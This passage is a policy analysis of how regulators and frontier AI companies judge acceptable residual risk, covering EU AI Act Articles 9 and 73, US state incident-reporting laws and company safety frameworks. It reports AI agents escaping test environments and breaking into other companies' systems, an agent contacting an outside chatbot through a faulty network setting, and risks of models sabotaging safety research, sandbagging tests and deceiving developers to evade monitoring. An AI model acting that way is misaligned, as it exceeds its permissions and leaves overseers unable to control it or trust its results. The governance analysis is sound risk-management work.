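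NIST concedes in *Framing Risk* that using the framework alone will not create the accountability and incentives that effective risk management needs. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the problem of specifying a risk tolerance remains unsolved. The framework is therefore most useful to an organisation that already wants to manage its risks, or that answers to someone who can check whether it does. A completed register helps with such checks because it contains claims that an outsider can test. For example, an auditor can check whether the weekly sample ever reached five errors and, if so, whether the duty manager switched off the assistant within the hour. European Union law goes further and requires providers of certain systems to judge residual risk.

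### The draft successor

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. The revision follows the White House's instructions, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework.

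## European and US state law: acceptable residual risk and incident reporting

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some of what NIST only recommends. A company that places a "high-risk" AI system on the EU market must ensure that the residual risk is acceptable and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act calls this company the provider, and it is usually the developer. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those used in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The bank's fee assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a system that assessed the creditworthiness of the bank's customers would be.

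### What Article 9 requires

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must first identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, then evaluate those risks and the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a credit-scoring system, such misuse might include an employer using the scores to screen job applicants.

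Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate other risks that show up in data from the system's use after sale. Once monitoring reveals an unforeseen failure, the provider has to treat it like any other known risk. Until then, the provider's main duty is to keep monitoring for such failures, much as it is under NIST's Manage 2.3.

Unlike NIST, the EU ranks the possible treatments. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider of the credit-scoring system might remove postcodes from the data because they can reveal ethnicity, then add human review of borderline refusals, and finally warn banks about groups for whom the scores are less accurate. A warning is the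 cheapest of these measures, so without the ranking many providers would probably use only warnings.

Under Article 9(5), the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. The two tests identify different problems. If a machine has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury in a year, each may seem tolerable, but together they give about a 2% chance of at least one injury. A system with a low overall risk may also contain one hazard that is unacceptable for anyone to face.

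Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This makes it harder for a provider to raise its limit after seeing the results, which NIST's framework allows. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and Article 9 gives no numbers.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this would exempt grave risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which most need an acceptability test. The exemption is probably narrow in practice, because a provider can reduce most risks at least a little by telling deployers when not to use the system.

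### When the duty applies

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force six days before that date. Article 9 now applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

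Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A company that sells a credit-scoring system to private banks in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to meet Article 9 for that system. This gives providers a reason to release systems early and to put off major redesigns, including those that would make a system safer.

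The amendments did not postpone Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

### Who judges, and by what standard

Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the wording does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also certifies its own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before sale. National authorities can review the judgement later. If the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, the Omnibus gives most of this supervision to the European Commission's AI Office, which can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose fines.

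A reviewer may see the provider's reasoning only after an accident. People who know that a harm happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so they may blame the provider for accepting a risk that looked small at the time. The provider's best protection is a dated record of what it knew, like the register entry for the bank's assistant.

The standard has been in dispute since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard that orders measures much as Article 9 does: safe design, then protective measures, then information. On the usual reading of the EU rule, cost alone does not justify stopping. British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as "reasonably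 practicable", which allows them to stop when the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The difference can be large. Suppose the credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 100 people a year, at an average loss to each of €2,000, and the provider can take three measures:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Wrongful refusals prevented | Value of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
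| Correct errors in the training data | €50,000 | 60 | €120,000 |
| Have staff review borderline refusals | €100,000 | 20 | €40,000 |
| Have a second team review all other refusals | €1,000,000 | 10 | €20,000 |

A provider that simply compared costs with benefits would take only the first measure, leaving 40 wrongful refusals a year. Under the British rule it would probably have to take the second as well, leaving 20, because a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. It could decline the third, which costs 50 times its benefit. A provider that had to reduce risk as far as possible would take all three, leaving ten.

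Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined this choice in *Where Residual Risks Reside* and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, both of which discuss the 2021 proposal, not the final law. The later paper argues that the Commission's approach to acceptability was unworkable. It supports amendments from the European Parliament that would have made reasonableness and cost part of the judgement, and calls for more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected.

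The legislators dropped "as far as possible" from the final text but did not adopt Parliament's proposal to write reasonableness into the acceptability test. Legal scholars now disagree about whether a provider may weigh costs and whether a very useful system may carry more risk than a trivial one. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, although Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in how providers carry out the requirements. Technical standards are unlikely to resolve this disagreement, because no single threshold would suit credit scoring, border control and surgery.

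Both approaches also mainly determine when a provider may stop adding safeguards, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining ten wrongful refusals all fell on one ethnic group, the provider might have done everything feasible and still have a system that no one should sell. Article 9(5) separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a provider that has run out of feasible measures may have to abandon the product.

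### Risks to people who never agreed to them

The ten people refused credit had no say in whether ten was an acceptable number. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) offer a test that takes account of this for robots that keep learning after release. They argue that developers can never make such robots conform fully to human values, because people disagree about values and change them, and nobody can encode them completely. Harmful incidents will therefore continue. Although the remaining risk is unavoidable, they consider it acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

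A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. The assessment should cover how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible and whether small harms could add up. A low probability does not make a catastrophe acceptable, but a frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair. Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. Assessments may also need revision. For example, playground equipment that was safe when it was built may burn children as summers get hotter, so its owners have to be able to change their assessment.

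A delivery robot on a city pavement is a harder case. The shop and its customers chose the service, but a blind pedestrian who trips over the robot did not. The operator can limit the harm by making the robot light and slow, but justifying the remaining risk is more difficult. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, and a rule requiring it would also ban cars. An elected council could decide on the pedestrians' behalf and make the operator compensate anyone hurt, regardless of fault. That is a reasonable substitute for consent, but it comes from ordinary politics and liability law. Van Lier and colleagues raise the question of who may accept a risk for others, but their criteria don't fully answer it.

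If the council withdraws the robot's permit after ten injuries, this revision protects other people but does not help the ten already hurt. Van Lier and colleagues recommend treating the introduction of such machines as a social experiment, carried out in small steps that someone can stop. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who can usually refuse or leave, pedestrians can leave this experiment only by staying off the pavement. For people who never agreed to take part, the bound on harm is the most important of the three conditions because it is the only one that protects them before anything has gone wrong.

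Article 9 is weaker on this point. It requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but does not require them to consult those groups or publish their reasons for accepting the risk.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that do not sign it must show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will be subject to it.

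Under the Code, a provider identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this process at least once before release. The Code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the risks in Chinese emergency plans.

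The provider has to write down its acceptance criteria. Under Measure 4.1, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the provider sets clear, measurable thresholds for each risk and explains how they guide its decisions. It usually sets these thresholds by defining tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and it estimates when they will reach the next tier. Under Measure 4.2, covered in the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the decision to develop, release or use the model depends on whether the provider has found the risks acceptable.

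The criteria must also include a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working. Suppose a company decides that its model must not enable more than 20% of untrained people to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and 18% succeed in tests. If the company's past tests have underestimated such rates by up to five percentage points, the true rate could be 23%. With a five-point margin, the model would pass only if 15% or fewer succeeded, so it would fail.

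The Code does not include the 20%. A provider chooses its own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The provider must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, and it may answer that they do not. The Code is stricter than NIST's framework about when and how a company sets its limit, but it still lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else.

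### What companies must report, and how soon

The Act defines a serious incident as a failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near-miss does not qualify. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Code has similar deadlines for general-purpose models and adds one for cybersecurity.

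| Kind of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

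These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely. A reasonable suspicion is also enough under the Code, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for incidents involving infrastructure. Signatories must update their reports and keep them for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

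After reporting, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate and take corrective action without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. That rule covers investigations, so it should not stop a provider from switching the system off. The national authority has seven days from the report to act. If the credit-scoring system began refusing everyone from one minority, ten people a day, and the provider and the authority each took all the time the law allows, 220 people would have been refused before the authority had to do anything. The provider's own response plan therefore has to work faster than the legal deadlines.

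California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, has a narrower definition. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
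- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

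New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broader definition of an incident than California's, which included certain events that only provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The changes brought the law, including its definition of an incident, close to California's, but New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

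Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server and copies its files, but nobody is hurt. In California this would probably not be reportable, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. It would become reportable if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, because that category requires no injury. New York's original bill would probably have covered the break-in. Under the EU Code, a serious cyberattack of this kind would have to be reported within five days. Many of the warnings that precede a disaster are therefore likely to go unreported under the state laws.

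The state laws also do not cover smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's use of training cost and computing power to decide who must report. They cite a June demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They propose criteria based on a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. They also want everyone in the supply chain to report, since the developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what happens to it. Their case is strong for agents, because a less capable model with access to a company's payments may do more damage than a powerful one without it. But requiring every deployer to report would produce many more reports to review.

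### Failures during testing

The EU Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. This exemption became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

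The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into a real company's server is acting in the real world, but the company testing it can argue that it meant to run a simulation. If the test is judged by that intention, it stays exempt however badly it was isolated and however much damage it does. The other reading is that the test should be judged by what happened, so a company loses the exemption when its containment fails. This gives companies a better reason to isolate their tests and protects outsiders who never agreed to take part, but it fits the definition less well.

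The exemption is also weaker for a model already on sale, because it covers only activity before release. Signatories of the Code have accepted that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, can still apply to a company outside the AI Act.

### The case for short deadlines and its limits

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority that receives three similar reports in a week from companies that use the same model has good reason to suspect the model, even though a provider that sees only one of the failures may reasonably treat it as a fluke. Delayed reporting also harms victims if the problem is still going on.

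One reason companies might delay reporting a serious incident is the fear that a report will look like a confession. The Code therefore states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also notes that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories should keep records before one occurs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is more cautious. At NIST's May workshop, it warned governments in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the problem is real because, as Brennen points out, it can take weeks to understand an AI failure. A hasty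 report that misidentifies the faulty component may lead other companies to repair one that works while the actual fault continues to cause harm.

Reporting in stages answers much of this concern. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The first report could describe the harm, name the system, give a contact and mark the cause as unknown. An engineer could write that in an hour, even during an emergency. Staged reports help less when a company cannot tell whether an event meets the legal definition, as with California's test of "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The company may then spend the first days consulting lawyers.

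The Frontier Model Forum also warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. A longer reporting deadline would not solve this problem. If California's emergency officials were told of an incident within 24 hours, they could send ambulances or warn hospitals, but they generally could not switch off the model, revoke an agent's passwords or restore an earlier version. Only the developer or deployer could do that, and only if it had prepared beforehand.

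## How frontier AI companies decide that remaining risk is acceptable

The EU's Code of Practice leaves each developer to set its own level of acceptable risk. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, do this in published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. The frameworks cover catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and leave everyday errors, such as a misquoted bank fee, to other policies.

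### From a dangerous capability to a release

A company first names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe and sets a threshold for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Suppose tests of inherent risk show that a new model can give such help when its filters are off. The company might then filter dangerous requests, exempt only vetted scientists, and pay outsiders to report ways around the filters. The residual risk comes from the people who can still get the help.

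A model that falls short of every threshold needs none of the extra safeguards, so one mistaken capability test can undermine the whole process. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss emerging risks, and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold.

The three best-known frameworks use different words for the final judgement on whether remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

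| Company | How it judges the remaining risk | Who decides | What it promises for incidents after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether the "leftover risk" is "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The policy contains no response plan. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports that it has broken the policy. |
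| OpenAI | Whether safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the decisions. | OpenAI added a separate procedure for disclosing incidents in September 2026. |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) shows that the risk is acceptably low | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind updates the safety case as it learns more, and aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks to the public. |

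Anthropic's standard could in principle allow a large benefit to justify a large risk. OpenAI's wording concerns how far the company has reduced the risk, which resembles the EU debate about when a provider may stop adding safeguards. An outsider can't tell from any of the three phrases which models would fail to meet the standard.

### Anthropic's change of standard

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this promise with a weaker one. It lists safeguards that Anthropic expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not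 commit to adopting alone.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

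The new policy allows "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Suppose five companies each sell a model that would help an attacker equally well. Each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own would barely matter, because the attacker would use one of the other four. If all five act on this argument, the risk remains, although they could remove it by all withdrawing their models.

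Anthropic has limited the use of the argument. If it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These rules make the reasoning visible, but five companies could still reach the same conclusion.

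### A worked example: the risk of sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the risk reports that its policy now requires. It covered sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems uses them, on its own initiative, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as by tampering with safety research on its successors. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, so it explained a risk the company was already taking.

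Anthropic judged the residual risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave two general reasons, each with moderate confidence: the model did not appear to have consistent dangerous goals, and it did not appear able to carry out complex sabotage reliably without someone noticing. Anthropic did not consider these reasons sufficient, so it also examined each of the most plausible routes to sabotage, including the checks that would hinder the model. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall assessment of the risk level but criticised some of the arguments.

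The two reasons may fail together, like the overlapping filters in the first section's example. A model with hidden goals would have a motive to do badly on tests of its sabotage ability, so the same deception could undermine both reasons. Analysing individual routes is important because access limits and code review can still work when the judgement of the model's character is wrong.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The first, issued in February 2026, covered several categories of catastrophic risk. For each category, the company's policy requires an account of the evidence, the safeguards and the absolute risk that remains, followed by an overall assessment and a comparison with the benefits. Such a report is much more informative than a statement that a model has passed its tests. Readers can still disagree about whether a "very low" risk is low enough,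 since the phrase could mean one chance in a thousand to one person and one in a million to another.

### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in a risk category needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

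In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about who did the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

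OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company combines four protections: training a model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that people can intervene. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

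OpenAI changes its mix of protections at each stage. During research, it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models off the internet and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. In the next stage, employees use the model, which now has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before this stage, the company tests the model on replayed records of its employees' coding work. After public release, it also searches across accounts for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

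OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It operates on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. The design therefore suits unforeseen failures as well as foreseeable ones.

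The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the instruction. On September 20 an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocks. A faster switch would have saved far less time here than a faster decision. OpenAI now pauses the work automatically when a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet.

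Monitoring on this scale requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

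In the section on incident response and disclosure, OpenAI commits to investigating any safeguard breach, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclosing it publicly where possible and appropriate. This covers near-misses that the California and EU reporting rules would leave out. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and OpenAI says it also looks for incidents itself.

OpenAI had announced deadlines for this procedure in September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company would publish cases within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, would take longer. Those organisations may have the most urgent need to know, so a plan should provide for warning them privately long before publication.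 Disagreements about disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on releases, so the group may have to consider whether to disclose an incident that casts doubt on a release it recommended.

### What outside evaluators found

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

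Overall scores for the twelve companies ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard alone does not explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories fixed in advance, so their plans were weakest for failures that no threshold covers. Governance scores varied more. Anthropic received 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, where the median was zero, and 50% for its procedures for escalating incidents.

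The scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also involved judgement, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the evaluators. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on judgement, because anyone can check whether a framework states a limit.

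Later documents address only part of the criticism. Anthropic's 2026 policy added the regular risk reports, each with an overall risk assessment, but it still sets no measurable tolerance for catastrophic harm and, as the table shows, includes no incident response plan. Anthropic says that separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy, so it may well have such a plan elsewhere.

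OpenAI has made more progress on incident response than on risk tolerance. An outsider with access to its records could check whether it meets its disclosure deadlines and its 35-second limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU law. However, OpenAI still has not defined "sufficiently minimized" numerically.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk tolerance

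A capability threshold describes what a model can do. It doesn't specify how likely or how severe harm would be, and a risk tolerance has to limit both.

Suppose a model has crossed the biological threshold, and 20 people a year try to use it to make a weapon. The filters stop 95% of them, so one gets through. If that person has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, the company can expect 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If the model becomes ten times as popular and 200 people try, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade, even though the capability, threshold and filters are the same.

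A company with a tolerance of 0.02 attacks a year would have to respond to this growth, for instance by improving its filters until they stopped at least 99% of attempts, but a company with only a threshold would have no reason to, since the model had crossed it long before. Without a tolerance, a company also can't explain why a filter should stop 95% of attempts rather than 99%. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend pairing each measure of capability with a required measure of how well the safeguards work, and using a risk model to show that the pair keeps residual risk within the tolerance.

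The calculation also requires a list of the ways an attack could happen. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems that people combine with it.

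### Adding up the risks a company has accepted

Companies mostly assess each dangerous capability separately, although the public is exposed to all of them at once. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement. Even if the safeguards in each category are adequate, someone still has to decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

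The EU AI Act's test of overall residual risk covers the combined risk from one high-risk system, but not the combined risk across companies. Suppose each of five companies accepts a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year in each of four categories. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% a year and about 26% over three years, even though each company could truthfully report that it never accepted an annual risk above 0.5% in any category.

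Adding up the risks from each category can also give the wrong answer. If several categories depend on the same safeguard, one failure may cause several disasters at once. The chance of at least one disaster is then lower than the sum suggests, but the worst case is more severe. Risks can also reinforce each other. A model that is good at hacking might help a thief steal another model's parameters and remove its protection against biological misuse. Separate assessments of hacking and biology could both miss this risk.

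Anthropic has promised an overall risk assessment, which at least requires someone to consider whether the combined risk is acceptable. But its policy gives no method for combining the risk categories and sets no limit on the total. A company could start by requiring the executives who approve a release to look at every risk they have already accepted, including those from older models still in use.

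### The companies' reply on probabilities

The companies mainly reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. They have no record of AI-enabled pandemics to calculate a rate from, and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, in a form that can change with the evidence.

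OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

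This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure. In the example above, the 1% chance that a determined person succeeds could easily be ten times too high or too low, and the final estimate would be off by the same factor. A company that published "0.01 attacks a year" would be overstating how precisely it knew the risk.

Uncertainty in risk estimates is a weak reason for not setting a limit on risk. A company can decide that it will not accept more than 0.02 expected attacks a year without knowing whether its model meets that limit. If its estimate runs from 0.001 to 0.1, it cannot show that the risk is tolerable, which is important to know before a release. The limit also does not have to be a probability. For example, a company could refuse to release a model if any outside team found a reliable way around its biological filters within 1,000 hours of work.

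Even under uncertainty, a company has to decide how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders then find it harder to examine that tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it.

### Who checks the decision

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report found no established way to validate a company's decision to accept a risk before the company releases a model. METR's review of the sabotage report was valuable, but it came months after Opus 4 went on sale.

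Anthropic's current policy has a similar timing problem. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then share it with the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Their review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. Anthropic says it hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

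OpenAI began a different experiment in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors inside a company can see evidence earlier, and can see evidence that never reaches a public report. But they depend on the company for access, so it matters whether OpenAI could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

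### Deciding to wait

A company can also decide not to take a risk, which is called avoidance in risk treatment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause avoided the risk of public misuse of those models, at least for a time. Anthropic could instead have released them with the existing filters and accepted the remaining risk.

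The pause goes beyond the general promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing when its specific commitments to delay do not apply. Outsiders can also verify a pause more easily than a claim that filters are good enough, since anyone can see whether a new model is for sale.

If Anthropic waits to release a model, it gives up revenue and may lose customers to competitors whose filters are no better. Researchers and businesses go without a more capable model, and security teams can't use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. If most of the people who would have misused the new model use a rival's instead, waiting may do little to make the public safer. Anthropic made this argument in February for not promising to pause alone.

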